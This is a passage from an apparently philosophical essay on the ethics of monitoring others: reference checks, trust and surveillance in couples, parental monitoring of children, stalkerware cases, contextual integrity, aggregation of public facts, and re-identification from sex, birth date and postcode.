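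A landlord receives a hundred applications for a flat and has doubts about ten of the applicants. If she asks all hundred for a reference from a previous landlord, an applicant who receives the request learns nothing about her opinion of him, because the chance that she doubts him is still 10 percent. Now suppose she asks only the ten she doubts and five others chosen on a whim. Anyone who receives the request and knows how she chooses can conclude that the chance she doubts him is about 67 percent, even though the letter and the effort of finding a reference are the same. If she instead asked a random sample of all the applicants, those selected would learn as little about her opinion of them as if she had asked everyone.

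The landlord can misuse this excuse. If she asks only applicants with foreign surnames for references, she treats all of those applicants alike, but each request still expresses her view of people with such names. Believing the references when they arrive doesn't put this right. Marušić and White describe a listener who despises a speaker's ethnic group as dishonest, but believes him on one occasion because lying would be against the speaker's interests. She believes him as much as the evidence supports, but there is still something wrong with how she treats him. The landlord can also use a rule for everyone to target one person, by adopting it on the day he applies and dropping it once he has gone.

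A universal check is also no less intrusive than a selective one. A landlord who demanded medical records from every applicant would single nobody out, but she would pry into the health of a hundred people instead of ten, nearly all of whom had given her no reason to. Universal checks work best when they collect little information for an obvious purpose, or when they are temporary. An intelligence agency may have an experienced officer shadow each new recruit for the first few months, since mistakes could get people killed. A recruit has little reason to take this personally, but she would if hers continued after everyone else's had stopped.

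Anna can't use the landlord's defence, because she has only one partner. In *Trust and Contingency Plans*, Chae (2023) explains why it would be a poor defence anyway. In one of her cases, a woman presents her fiancé with a prenuptial agreement under which he must pay her $1 million if he is unfaithful. The political theorist Russell Hardin offers something like a justification. He says that infidelity is common, and that people can't reasonably expect their own partners to be dramatically different from others in their long-run commitments. Chae objects that someone who reasons this way sees her relationship as one of a type that sometimes fails, and is already acting as if hers might. "I would ask anyone" reassures an applicant for a flat, but to a fiancé it means that his promise has made no difference to what she expects of him.

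Chae contrasts this with a couple who work out together how they would divide their property if they parted. Neither threatens the other with a penalty, and both want the arrangement. She leaves open whether even this is consistent with trust, since it may depend on whether they promised to love each other for life or only to try.

Chae is less convincing about a smaller case. Andy is always late, and when he promises to be on time for dinner, his friend Abby says with a smile that he is paying if he is late. Chae thinks Andy's hurt is justified, because Abby is managing him when she should treat his promise as settling the matter. Warman's conditions suggest otherwise, since Andy's record gives Abby reasonable doubts. Chae's standard is too demanding for someone who has often been left waiting alone at a restaurant, and Andy could regain Abby's trust by keeping his promises.

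### Does monitoring destroy trust?

Checking up on someone might damage a valuable relationship of trust even if it insults nobody. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, describes trust as accepted vulnerability to another person's power to harm you, which comes with their power to look after something you care about. Someone who trusts gives the other person discretion and is willing to wait for an account of how they used it. Baier therefore calls trust an alternative to vigilance, and she counts a badly timed demand for an account among the things that go wrong in trusting relationships. She imagines a wife who doesn't trust her husband but can count on his fidelity because she controls the money and he knows that she has reliable spies.

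Philosophers have drawn two conclusions from ideas like these. The strong thesis is that monitoring someone already means not trusting them, at least with whatever is being monitored. The moderate thesis is that monitoring erodes trust, so the two can coexist for a time. In their stock example, parents watch a babysitter by remote video. On the strong thesis, parents who watch the video from a restaurant are not trusting her with the children that evening. On the moderate thesis, they may trust her to some extent, but they will trust her less the more they watch, or she will stop trusting them when she notices the camera.

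Both theses are plausible only if they are restricted to monitoring that is meant to reduce the risk of being let down. If the parents work from home and can't help hearing the babysitter through the wall, they are observing her all day without distrusting her.

Even with that restriction, couples therapy is a problem for the moderate thesis. Alice and Sam have been together for ten years when Alice receives a message that Sam meant for someone else. Sam admits to a months-long affair with a colleague, and Alice agrees to stay if it ends. Promises won't help much, because Sam has just shown that his are unreliable. Therapists who treat such couples commonly support some monitoring. The unfaithful partner may give the other access to his phone and computer, keep receipts and hotel bills, or check in by video when he is away. Alice would be monitoring Sam precisely to lower her risk, and the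 therapists expect it to help her trust him again.

This is good evidence against the claim that monitoring always erodes trust, but it doesn't show that monitoring usually leaves trust unharmed, and it doesn't affect the babysitter's case. The same therapists advise couples to agree on a time limit and to loosen the checks as Sam proves reliable, because permanent surveillance sends a couple back to where they began. That advice makes sense only if monitoring erodes trust when it goes on too long. Experienced therapists find monitoring useful alongside better communication and time together, but the evidence is mostly clinical advice and case studies, which can't show that couples who refuse to monitor recover less well.

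The strong thesis is easier to defend. Perhaps Sam destroyed Alice's trust completely, and it came back only as she stopped checking, in which case she never monitored and trusted him at the same time. A critic can reply that Alice must have kept some trust in Sam, or she would have left instead of asking for receipts. Her monitoring also aims to repair the relationship, while the parents' does not. The reply is reasonable if trust comes in degrees. A defender could still say that Alice kept hope rather than trust, and it is hard to see what observation would settle the matter.

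This does little to justify Anna reading Ben's phone while he sleeps, because Sam had betrayed Alice, agreed to the checks, and knew when they were happening. Whether partners may monitor each other without such an agreement depends on more than trust. A closer case is someone whose former partners cheated on her, and who asks a new partner who has done nothing wrong for similar openness while she learns to rely on him. He may agree out of love, but he would be accepting a burden because of what other people did, and he could fairly decline.

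Baier adds that not all trust is worth keeping. Members of a death squad may trust each other completely, and a firm can exploit its staff for years while seeming friendly and familial. An employee who asks to see such a firm's accounts may spoil the pleasant atmosphere but help her colleagues. So damage to trust counts against a check only if the trust was good for the people in it. Even then, the damage is a loss to both Anna and Ben, but it wrongs Ben only if he was entitled to Anna's trust.

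### The hidden costs of control

Economists have tested whether people respond badly when someone shows distrust in them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld 2006) reports an experiment in which participants played a game in pairs. One player, the agent, starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to give to the other, the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum or leave the agent free, in which case a purely selfish agent would give nothing.

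A principal facing only selfish agents should always impose the minimum. But most agents gave less when the principal did so, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a signal of distrust. Suppose the minimum is 10 units, each worth 2 to the principal. A selfish agent now gives 10 instead of nothing, and the principal gains 20. An agent who would freely have given 30 takes offence and gives 10, and the principal loses 40. Whether imposing the minimum benefits the principal depends on how many agents of each sort there are and how high the minimum is. Kosfeld and Falk found that the principal's payoff did not consistently rise or fall as control increased.

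The result was hard to reproduce at full strength. *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer 2007) repeated the version with a medium level of control. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer 2010) reported three repetitions with 364 subjects, whose results "largely conflict" with the original. The published article, *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner 2011), covers four repetitions with 476 subjects and reports that they "largely confirm" that hidden costs exist, though these are usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. The findings changed less than the wording, since the 2010 paper had also found hidden costs, mostly small. Overall, the studies suggest that many people resent control, but that their resentment usually costs the controller less than the original experiment indicated.

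Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their subjects the original study's questionnaire, which asked how motivated they would be in imagined work situations. Their answers resembled those in the original study, even though their behaviour did not. The team then ran the game with 228 more subjects, who received a flat fee however they played, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem more willing to punish distrust when doing so costs them nothing.

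The game is only a partial model of checking up on someone. The principal restricts what the agent can do but never investigates him, so setting a minimum is more like Abby's threat about the dinner bill than like a camera in the living room. The experiments also measure effort, and people can be insulted without reducing their effort. A babysitter who is insulted to find the camera may still look after the children as carefully as before because she is too proud, or too short of money, to do anything else.

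### AI assistants that ask why

An AI assistant can put its users in the same position as the landlord's applicants. A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the assistant asks why she wants to know. Another says he is a nurse, and the assistant asks him to prove it. It is unclear whether an AI system holds the sort of belief that could wrong anyone, but the users' complaint doesn't depend on that. A company decided when the assistant should ask, and the company is responsible for what the questions imply.

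If the assistant asks everyone who makes a certain request the same question, it singles out no one, but if it asks only users who write poor English or have mentioned their religion, it resembles the landlord with her list of foreign surnames. A user can't tell from her own conversation which is happening. She may feel accused by a question that everybody gets, or fail to notice that only people like her are asked. Developers could largely prevent the mistaken sense of accusation by having the assistant explain that it asks everyone who makes that request. Only someone who compares many conversations can detect selective questioning.

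AI developers' published guidance discourages presuming the worst of users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tell them to assume best intentions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the familiar failures of over-caution. It notes that Claude usually can't verify who is writing, and recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be the best policy for all of them. This applies the landlord's universal rule to answers. The approach also allows suspicion of a request without suspicion of the person making it, since the constitution says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million would use the help to harm others.

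The case for checking is strongest for requests of that kind. The assistant can't see the user's face or remember her past conduct, as a pharmacist might, and one dangerous user could do more harm than mildly offending a great many others would. When the assistant would otherwise refuse, asking for a reason may also be kinder, because it gives an honest user a way to get what she needs.

But a typed reason is very weak evidence. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest motive to prepare a good story, so asking for a reason mainly burdens those who answer honestly. Proof of identity is harder to fake, but users may have good reason to keep their documents private, and the company would have to store or at least handle them. Requiring proof may be justified for help with dangerous pathogens. But the assistant gains nothing by asking why a user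 wants to know about cleaning products when the answer is printed on the bottles.

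## When may people monitor their partners or children?

Sam agreed to let Alice go through his phone, so whatever harm the checking did them, she was not spying on him. Monitoring someone means checking repeatedly or continuously on what they do. Most people who monitor a partner or a child do so without that person's agreement. They usually say they are protecting somebody, and often they are, but that doesn't settle how much they may look at.

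Allen's **anti-spying principle** is a presumption against spying on other adults. She makes exceptions for people who spy because they have a genuine duty to look after someone or need to defend themselves or others. Her "virtuous spy" has such a reason and still chooses a method that respects the target as far as possible.

She reads the duty of care narrowly for adults. A parent may closely monitor what a dangerously overweight child eats, but a wife may not do the same to her overweight husband. She makes an exception for adults who can no longer look after themselves. If a man has Alzheimer's disease, his daughter may secretly check that he is paying his bills and locking his doors.

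Allen's exception for self-protection is wider. Lovers and spouses are sometimes the people who can harm us most, and she thinks this can justify spying on them, both to deal with threats and to avoid "undeserved humiliation and ruin". Affairs are humiliating, so almost anyone who suspects one could claim this exception, which makes her limits on it important. She says a would-be spy should first rule out less harmful ways of getting the information.

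Anna fails that test. She can ask Ben where he was, and if she doesn't believe him, she can put off signing the lease. At worst, she would lose the flat. If she had noticed large withdrawals from their joint savings and feared that Ben would move the rest as soon as she asked, she would have a reason to look before speaking to him. But that would only be a reason to look at the savings account, which is hers too, and not at his sister's messages.

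### Wrongdoers and lovers

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey defended a much broader permission in 1971. In one of his examples, a father spies on his young daughter and the older man who is having an affair with her. McCloskey thinks neither can complain, because the daughter is a minor and the man, if he knew her age, has put the affair outside his private life by his own conduct.

Allen agrees that nobody has a privacy right to abuse a child. She would let the father confront the man, go to the police, or turn up at the man's house to interrupt them. But she thinks the man still has some right to privacy. The father would go too far if he broke in to steal the man's diaries, or bugged his psychotherapist's office hoping to hear a confession. She compares this to torturing a bank robber for proof of the robbery, which would be wrong even if he was guilty.

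A further problem with McCloskey's principle is that it covers only people who have done wrong, and people often spy because they don't yet know whether someone has. Anna may have permission to read Ben's messages if he spent those evenings with a lover, but not if he spent them with a debt adviser, because then he has forfeited nothing. She can't tell which until she has looked, so the principle can't help her decide whether to look. It is more useful to the father, if he already knows about the affair and only wants evidence.

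McCloskey also discusses a man who wants to marry a woman and suspects that she has a child she hasn't told him about. McCloskey thinks the man may check behind her back without invading her privacy. According to Allen, McCloskey gives several reasons in turn: the man has a right to know, the woman has waived her privacy by something she freely did, or the two are accountable to each other because they are in love. He settles on love, saying that a lover wants to know the beloved more fully and so may have to find things out against her wishes.

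Allen accepts the part about accountability. She thinks engaged couples may owe each other information about their pasts and some openness about the present. But someone who is owed an answer may not just take it. If an employer fails to send a worker her annual wage statement, she can demand it and ask why it is late, but she can't break into the employer's files. Allen also asks where McCloskey's lover would have to stop. He might steal the woman's diary, or find and question her elderly aunt in a nursing home.

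A stronger example from McCloskey is a woman who may have a serious but treatable disease and is too frightened to see a doctor. Her partner may well be right to find out what is wrong, but it is doubtful that his love is what justifies him. A sister or flatmate with the same grounds for fear would have much the same reason to act, and he would have no such reason if he suspected only a cold, however much he loved her. Since the woman is an adult, he should also talk to her first, and he may have to accept it if she refuses treatment.

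### A bedroom window in Mississippi

Allen tests her principle on a real custody dispute that led to *Plaxico v. Michael* (1999), decided by the Mississippi Supreme Court. After Glenn Michael's divorce, his ex-wife had custody of their young daughter, and the two lived in a cabin she rented from him. Rita Plaxico moved in, and Michael heard rumours that the women were lovers. One night in June 1993 he crept up to a window and saw them having sex. He fetched a camera from his truck and took three photographs of Plaxico sitting in bed, naked from the waist up. He gave them to his lawyer, applied for custody and won. Plaxico sued him for intruding on her seclusion.

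The trial judge dismissed her claim because he thought that Michael was entitled to gather evidence to protect his child. The Mississippi Supreme Court upheld the dismissal on a different ground. The majority accepted that Plaxico could expect privacy in her bedroom, but held that her claim failed because the law required conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and Michael's was not. They added that most reasonable people would think he was justified. Four justices dissented.

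Michael's need to know was weak. He said he was worried about his daughter's welfare, but he set out to prove that her mother had a girlfriend, and the photographs could show nothing about how well the two women looked after the child. Even if, as the majority said, a father would have objected just as much to an affair with a man, evidence of that affair would have shown no more about the child's welfare. Allen observes that Americans disagree about whether having a gay parent harms a child, and she thinks that people who spy readily to expose controversial intimate conduct undermine the idea of a private life.

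Even if the relationship had mattered, Michael chose one of the most invasive ways of proving it. Justice Banks, dissenting, cited a standard legal illustration of an invasion of privacy, in which a private investigator watches someone's bedroom through a telescope for two weeks and takes intimate photographs for use in a lawsuit. Allen thinks Michael should have tried a frank conversation first. His ex-wife might not have answered honestly, since Mississippi still treated consensual sodomy as a crime. But that law was also a reason not to photograph her, because the pictures put her at risk of prosecution as well as of losing custody.

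Michael also gathered information about the wrong person. Justice McRae pointed out in a separate dissent that Plaxico was not a party to the custody case, so at best only pictures of Michael's ex-wife could have helped him. All three photographs were of Plaxico. Even if a divorced father may investigate his child's mother, he needs a further justification for photographing her lodger in bed.

### A recorder on a yacht

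Allen is more sympathetic to Jeanine Pirro, a former district attorney in New York State who was running for state attorney general in 2006. Her husband, Albert, had been to prison for tax fraud and had fathered a child with another woman during the marriage. Pirro admitted that she had suspected him of another affair and had talked about secretly taping him. Allen thinks she was justified in spying. News reports linking her husband to organised crime had already ended her attempt to become lieutenant governor, and she wanted to learn of any new scandal before her opponents did. She also knew that he lied about such things, so there was little point in asking him.

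News reports from the time make Pirro's need look less clear. According to CBS News' *'Love Bug' Scandal Rocks New York*, she discussed the recording in mid-2005, more than a year before the election. She may already have had a campaign in mind, since The Independent's *Trump swears in ex-Fox News star* reports that she announced a run for the US Senate that August. But in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Feds Probe NY Atty. General Hopeful*, she said she was angry and had her husband followed to see whether her suspicion was true. If anger was her whole reason, she was in the same position as any other spouse who suspects an affair. Allen may have found a good justification that was not Pirro's reason for acting.

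Allen objects mainly to Pirro's methods. Pirro had turned to Bernard Kerik, a former New York police commissioner who had left public life in disgrace, and Allen thinks it is itself a fault to entrust spying to someone of doubtful character. The two discussed hiding a recorder on the couple's yacht. Pirro only wanted to know whether her husband was having an affair, but a recorder would have captured the conversations of everyone who came aboard. By this standard she did better to have him followed, which would show where he went and whom he met without anyone listening to his guests.

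Unnamed sources quoted by CBS News said that the recorder was never used and that Kerik's investigation found no firm evidence of an affair. Gothamist's *Andrew Cuomo and Jeanine Pirro have a contentious past* reports that prosecutors never charged Pirro. It was also unclear whether taping her husband would have been illegal. Allen cites two federal appeals courts that disagreed in the 1970s about whether the wiretapping law made an exception for spouses.

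The plan became public through another case of over-collection. The Bronx district attorney's office was recording Kerik's conversations for an unrelated investigation, and its staff heard Pirro describe her marriage. The tapes then went to federal prosecutors. Pirro fairly complained about prosecutors who pry into the lives of married couples, but her husband's guests could have made a similar complaint about her.

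### Stalkerware

Pirro needed a security consultant and access to a boat, but a jealous spouse can now buy **stalkerware**, software that secretly reports activity on someone else's phone or computer to the person who installed it. In a complaint against one seller, SpyFone, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that its apps collected photos, text messages, web histories and locations without the phone owner's knowledge. According to the complaint, one app let the buyer take pictures, turn on the microphone and record calls remotely. Buyers could also send text messages that appeared to come from the phone's owner.

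Software like this can't meet Allen's limits on method, even if the buyer has a real need to know something. Someone who wants to find out where his wife was on Thursday also receives everything she writes on other days, and everything her friends write to her. The software also lets him send messages in her name, which has nothing to do with finding out where she was.

In *Mobile Spyware in Abusive Relationships*, Doerfler presented research with Rahul Chatterjee and others that was due to be published in 2018. According to the presentation, one in three women and one in six men experience violence from a partner. Doerfler reported that hundreds of tracking and monitoring apps existed, that open web forums gave abusers instructions, and that one product's website advertised it for catching cheating spouses. Doerfler also noted that many couples share passwords and devices, so an abuser may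 need no special software.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), a qualitative study with 89 participants, also found that abusers used technology to monitor, threaten, impersonate and harass their partners. Many did so without technical skill, through the ordinary interface that any user sees. This kind of study can show how abusers operate but not how many there are.

An abuser can offer Anna's excuse that he has to protect himself from being deceived, so his stated motives are poor evidence that his monitoring is legitimate. His behavior is better evidence, such as whether he keeps watching after he has his answer or punishes his partner for seeing friends. The exception for self-protection fits the abused partner much better. If she secretly records his threats, she captures only what he says to her, and she has an obvious reason not to ask him first. Allen mentions a comparable business case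 in which a man was not held liable for secretly taping calls with an associate who was trying to cheat him.

Stalkerware also exposes its targets to strangers. The FTC says that in August 2018 an intruder broke into SpyFone's server and accessed data on some 2,200 people, including photos and audio recordings. The owner, Scott Zuckerman, told customers that he was working with security firms and would cooperate with the police, but did neither. A much larger leak put another seller, pcTattletale, out of business. Blasting News' *Bryan Fleming, produttore di spyware, evita il carcere dopo la condanna federale* (2026) reports that in 2024 a security researcher found a flaw that left millions of screenshots open to anyone online, some containing hotel guests' data. A hacker then obtained data on more than 138,000 people, including customers and the people they had spied on. A husband who installed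 pcTattletale may have meant to be the only person watching his wife, but he put her private data on a server he knew nothing about.

The FTC banned Zuckerman from the surveillance business in December 2021. Less than a year later, according to TechCrunch's *Serial spyware founder Scott Zuckerman wants the FTC to unban him*, leaked data linked people close to his company to another phone spyware operation, and the leak included SpyFone records he was supposed to have deleted. In June 2025 he asked the FTC to lift its order, arguing that SpyFone had closed and that the order burdened his new businesses. The FTC refused that December, citing among other things his failure to secure the personal data those businesses collected. NNEDV's *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* (2025), from a US network of groups against domestic violence, called the decision a meaningful victory for survivors.

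Security.NL's *Maker van stalkerware pcTattletale bekent schuld in VS* reports that Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to offences including hacking and selling surveillance software for unlawful use, in the first such US prosecution in more than ten years. On April 3, 2026, a court in San Diego sentenced him to time served and a $5,000 fine, according to Blasting News. Investigators had looked at the trade more widely, but only Fleming was within reach, because he ran his business from the United States. A fine of that size seems unlikely to deter anyone, and the customers, who chose whom to spy on, were not prosecuted in these cases.

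### Children

Parents may monitor a child in ways that partners may not monitor each other. Allen argues that this is because children often lack the judgement to protect their own long-term interests and are easy to victimise. She thinks that serious risks of suicide, violence, drug abuse, mental illness or sexual abuse justify intensive monitoring, in secret if necessary. She mentions the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado, where the killers' parents reportedly did not know that their sons kept weapons at home.

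Columbine is a less useful guide than it seems to when parents should search a teenager's bedroom, because we know only in hindsight which bedrooms needed searching. Suppose that one teenager in 100,000 is hiding weapons for an attack. If every parent searched for that reason, 99,999 out of 100,000 families would find no such weapons, and many parents would intrude on something private, such as a diary. But a mother who has found ammunition, or heard her son threaten a classmate, has grounds for searching his bedroom, and the stakes are high enough that she needn't be nearly certain he is planning an attack.

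In Allen's other example, parents at some American schools can see an online record of every item their child buys for lunch. She would let the parents of a seriously overweight child use this record, "and secretly so if necessary". But it is hard to see when secrecy would be necessary. Parents can also stop the child from paying in cash, so he couldn't easily avoid the record even if he knew about it. By her own rule that spies should prefer less harmful methods, the parents should tell him.

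The case for monitoring weakens as children grow up. A four-year-old has almost no claim to be out of her parents' sight, while a sixteen-year-old has friendships and perhaps a romance, and better judgement about both. Allen says that parents are less responsible for children who have left for university, and less entitled to monitor them. It would be strange if this changed all at once on an eighteenth birthday. Teenagers also need practice at making decisions when nobody is watching, so parents have a reason to stop checking somewhat before they feel ready.

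A serious enough risk can matter more than age. If a friend tells a seventeen-year-old's parents that their son has been writing about killing himself, they should look at his phone that night. A drop in his marks would not justify doing the same, although they could ask him about it.

At every age, it matters whether the child knows she is being monitored. A child who knows her mother can see her location can argue about it, or ask for it to stop when she turns fifteen. Secret monitoring gives her no such chance, so parents who do it need a reason to think openness would fail or make things worse. They have one if they suspect an adult is grooming their daughter online and has told her to delete his messages. Parents can also tell a child in advance that they won't read her messages unless they think she is in danger. If they later look without warning, she at least knew the rule.

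Parents who want to know what their children are doing also have a practical reason to be open about monitoring them. The psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents' knowledge of their adolescent children's lives comes largely from what the children tell them. Monitoring may still be useful, since teenagers with nothing to hide may talk more, and parents whose children hide the most have the greatest need for another source. But parents who are caught secretly reading messages risk having their children confide in them less.

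Permission to monitor one's own child doesn't extend to everyone the child talks to. Allen cites a 1991 case in which a woman and her father secretly recorded a phone call between her young son and the boy's father about the burning down of her house. The son later faced a criminal charge over the fire and sued his mother. The court held that a minor couldn't use the federal wiretapping law against a parent who had recorded him on an extension at home. She had about as good a reason to listen as a parent could have. But she also recorded the boy's father, and her duty to look after her son gave her no authority over another adult.

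Parents who go through a teenager's phone also read what her friends wrote, and most of those friends are children with parents of their own. A friend may have written to her about a divorce at home, or about being gay, and told no one else. Software that alerts a parent when a message suggests self-harm intrudes on these friends less than software that copies every conversation. Parents who read the messages themselves can be just as selective. A father worried about one stranger can read only that conversation.

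## Can putting together public facts about a person wrong them?

Anna could have found out about Ben's Thursdays without touching his phone. Suppose Ben once wrote a public review of a café on Mill Street, and a friend posted a public photograph of him outside it on a Thursday evening. A debt charity has its office above the café, and its website says that it sees clients only on Thursday evenings. Anna may look at each of these, but when she puts them together, she learns that Ben is probably in debt, which he has told only his adviser.

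Privacy scholars call this **aggregation**, which means combining pieces of information about a person so that together they reveal more than each does alone. It is hard to say what Ben's complaint would be. Anna was free to learn each fact, and if each step was permissible, taking all of them seems permissible too. The last step was only a thought, and she could hardly have had a duty not to think it.

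The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu reason similarly. They hold that nobody has a moral right not to be followed or stared at briefly, and they ask how the passage of time alone could create one. Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, replies with the example of a woman whose clothes are blown away by a gust of wind in the street. A passer-by who happens to see her does nothing wrong, but he wrongs her if he keeps looking, because he learns more about her the longer he looks and because people who go out in public consent to being seen but not to being stared at.

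Lundgren's example shows that a series of acts can be wrong even if the first act alone was not. It doesn't settle Ben's case, though, because the woman had covered what the passer-by saw, while Ben published his review himself. Ben still needs to explain how he can make a fact public and object to what other people do with it.

### Five features of a flow

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, built her theory of **contextual integrity** for cases like this. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she explains that privacy depends on whether a particular flow of information is appropriate, meaning it fits the norms of its setting, such as medicine, friendship or renting a home. She doesn't equate privacy with secrecy or control, since people share information about themselves and others all the time and social life depends on it.

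Nissenbaum describes every flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. "In confidence", "with the subject's consent" and "by court order" are all transmission principles.

In one of her examples, landlords expect tenants to provide details of their financial standing. When Ben applies for the flat, he sends his payslips to the landlord. Ben is both sender and subject, the landlord is the recipient, the type of information is income, and the transmission principle is that an applicant supplies it on request so that the landlord can decide whether the applicant can afford the rent. This flow is appropriate and violates nobody's privacy. It would stop being appropriate if the landlord forwarded the payslips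 to Ben's employer, which changes the recipient. It would also be inappropriate for the landlord to demand Ben's medical records or his sister's payslips, or to buy a record of Ben's spending from a data broker without telling him. In each case, the norms of renting don't allow at least one of the parameters.

This way of describing flows helps with facts that anyone can see. Other customers in a supermarket can see what is in your basket, and people often used to argue that you therefore have no privacy interest in it. Nissenbaum replies that ten people each glancing at your basket on a different day differs from one company recording it every time, because the recipient is different. A street camera changes both the recipient and the transmission principle. People in a street can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching the footage.

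In Ben's case, the type of information changes most. He told the café's future customers about its coffee, and his friend showed people a pleasant evening. Neither published anything about debt. Nissenbaum calls facts derived from other facts higher-order data, and she points out that companies usually apply to a derived fact only the loose norms for the facts it came from. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows they bought vitamins and still object to its knowing that they are pregnant. Nissenbaum thinks the norms about pregnancy should carry more weight, even if that means restricting what a shop may do with records of vitamin purchases.

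### Judging a new flow

A flow of information that breaks established norms is only a prima facie violation, since many new practices are improvements. Nissenbaum describes the new flow by its five parameters, compares it with existing practice, and then assesses whose interests it serves or damages, how it affects general values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting.

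Suppose a company offers landlords a service that reads applicants' public posts and predicts who will fall behind on rent. (Whether the company may collect the posts automatically is a separate question.) Landlords would lose less money, and some honest applicants with poor credit might benefit. Applicants whom the service misjudged would lose a home, probably without learning why. This seems unfair, and people might stop writing freely online if they knew landlords were reading.

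Disclosing information can also undermine the purpose of the setting it came from, which a simple count of winners and losers would miss. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear for their confidentiality may lie to doctors or stay away, which is bad for their own health and sometimes for other people's. If people could lose a flat for visiting a debt adviser, some would likewise stay away until their debts were worse, which would hurt their landlords too. The same reasoning can also favour disclosure. Nissenbaum would allow doctors to pass on information to public health officials, even against a patient's wishes, if it helped contain an infectious disease.

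Critics object that her method favors existing norms. She agrees that it does, but argues that established norms already represent a compromise between many people's interests. She admits that critical theorists may call this naive, because practices often become established when they suit powerful people, and she hopes that careful evaluation will expose the bad ones. She now also thinks that a flow of information can be evaluated without comparing it to an older practice, since some new flows resemble nothing that came before.

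The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis thinks Nissenbaum's theory would do harm if courts adopted it. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, he imagines a neutral judge deciding what sort of setting a search engine is. Nissenbaum compares it to a library, where readers expect confidentiality. Google could reply that its users are more like customers, or like a product it supplies to advertisers. The judge then has to weigh freedom, efficiency, security and several other values with no ranking among them. Diamantis expects companies to win many of these cases because they can afford to keep arguing, and a data practice that survives a court challenge can become part of what judges treat as normal when they assess the next one.

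His warning also matters outside the courts. If most couples searched each other's traces online before moving in together, Anna's search would fit the norm and Ben would lose the presumption in his favour. He could still argue that the norm was bad, but his argument would have to rest on values people dispute. Diamantis says that every rival theory may be worse. The theory seems most useful for noticing what has changed, and less reliable for deciding whether the change is acceptable.

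### Facts that were hard to collect

The law professor Daniel Solove (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, treats aggregation as a problem of its own, which arises when someone processes information rather than when they first collect it. He argues that scattered details reveal little about a person, but that together they form a portrait. People disclose these details without expecting anyone to combine them, and whoever does so gains power over the person portrayed. The portrait may also mislead, because it leaves out the circumstances in which each detail arose.

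This explains how Anna can learn something new after she stops looking at new sources. But not every combination is objectionable. A chart by Enterprivacy Consulting Group, based on Solove's work, illustrates aggregation with a credit bureau that combines someone's payment history from several lenders. Many borrowers benefit from this, since a lender who knew nothing about them might refuse them or charge them more. Their complaints tend to be about errors or about who else can see the file.

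The US Supreme Court considered an assembled file of public facts in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press organisation had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's criminal record, but only for entries that were already public record. A state commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime. The FBI kept criminal records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. An appeals court had thought Medico's privacy interest in the public entries was minimal.

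The Supreme Court disagreed. In its opinion, published in full by FindLaw, it saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. The justices noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public. They protected what the government's lawyers called the "practical obscurity" of the rap sheets, a phrase the Society of American Archivists traces to this case. They also made this a general rule for private citizens, so officials need not weigh each request separately.

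Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but not with such a broad rule. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopaedia entry *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, he gave the example of a candidate for Congress who had been convicted of tax fraud. Voters have a strong reason to know about such a conviction, however hard the record is to find.

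The case gives Ben limited support. The justices were interpreting an exemption in a freedom of information law, and they objected to releasing the file, not to the FBI's having compiled it. But their reasoning raises a moral question, because it seems odd that a person could gain a claim because other people are unwilling to travel between courthouses. One answer is that people reasonably plan their lives around what others are likely to find out. Another is that the effort deters people who are only curious, and who might look if they could get the file in a minute. Someone who spends a week in county archives usually has a serious reason.

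### How few facts it takes

Putting facts together can also reveal whom they are about. Suppose someone wants to know which of the 340 million people in the United States a record without a name describes. Each fact that halves the number of candidates provides one bit of information. Halving 340 million 28 times leaves about one person, so about 28 bits are enough to single someone out.

A person's sex gives one bit of information. A full date of birth has about 29,200 possible values (365 days in each of 80 years), which gives 14.8 bits, and the country's roughly 33,000 five-digit postcode areas give another 15. If people were evenly spread across these values, the three facts together would give about 31 bits, more than the 28 needed to single out one person among 340 million. There are about 1.9 billion possible combinations, so about 84 percent of people would have a unique one, and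 the rest would share theirs by chance.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87 percent of Americans were probably unique on these three facts. Philippe Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63 percent. The true figure should fall below 84 percent partly because people are not evenly spread. In a postcode area with 1,000 residents, about 98 percent would be unique on sex and date of birth, but in one with 50,000 only about 42 percent would be, and most people live in the more crowded areas. Golle's figure therefore looks more plausible. Even so, well over half the population could be identified by facts that few people treat as secret, and most of the others would share their combination with only a handful of people.

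Sweeney also demonstrated this with a particular person, Governor William Weld of Massachusetts. A state agency had released the medical records of state employees without their names, and she compared them with the public voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode area. Anyone with the released records and the voter list could therefore work out which hospital records were his.

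### Monsignor Burrill's phone

Records of where people go identify them even more easily, because few people share both a home and a workplace. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues reported in 2013 that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of 1.5 million mobile phone users.

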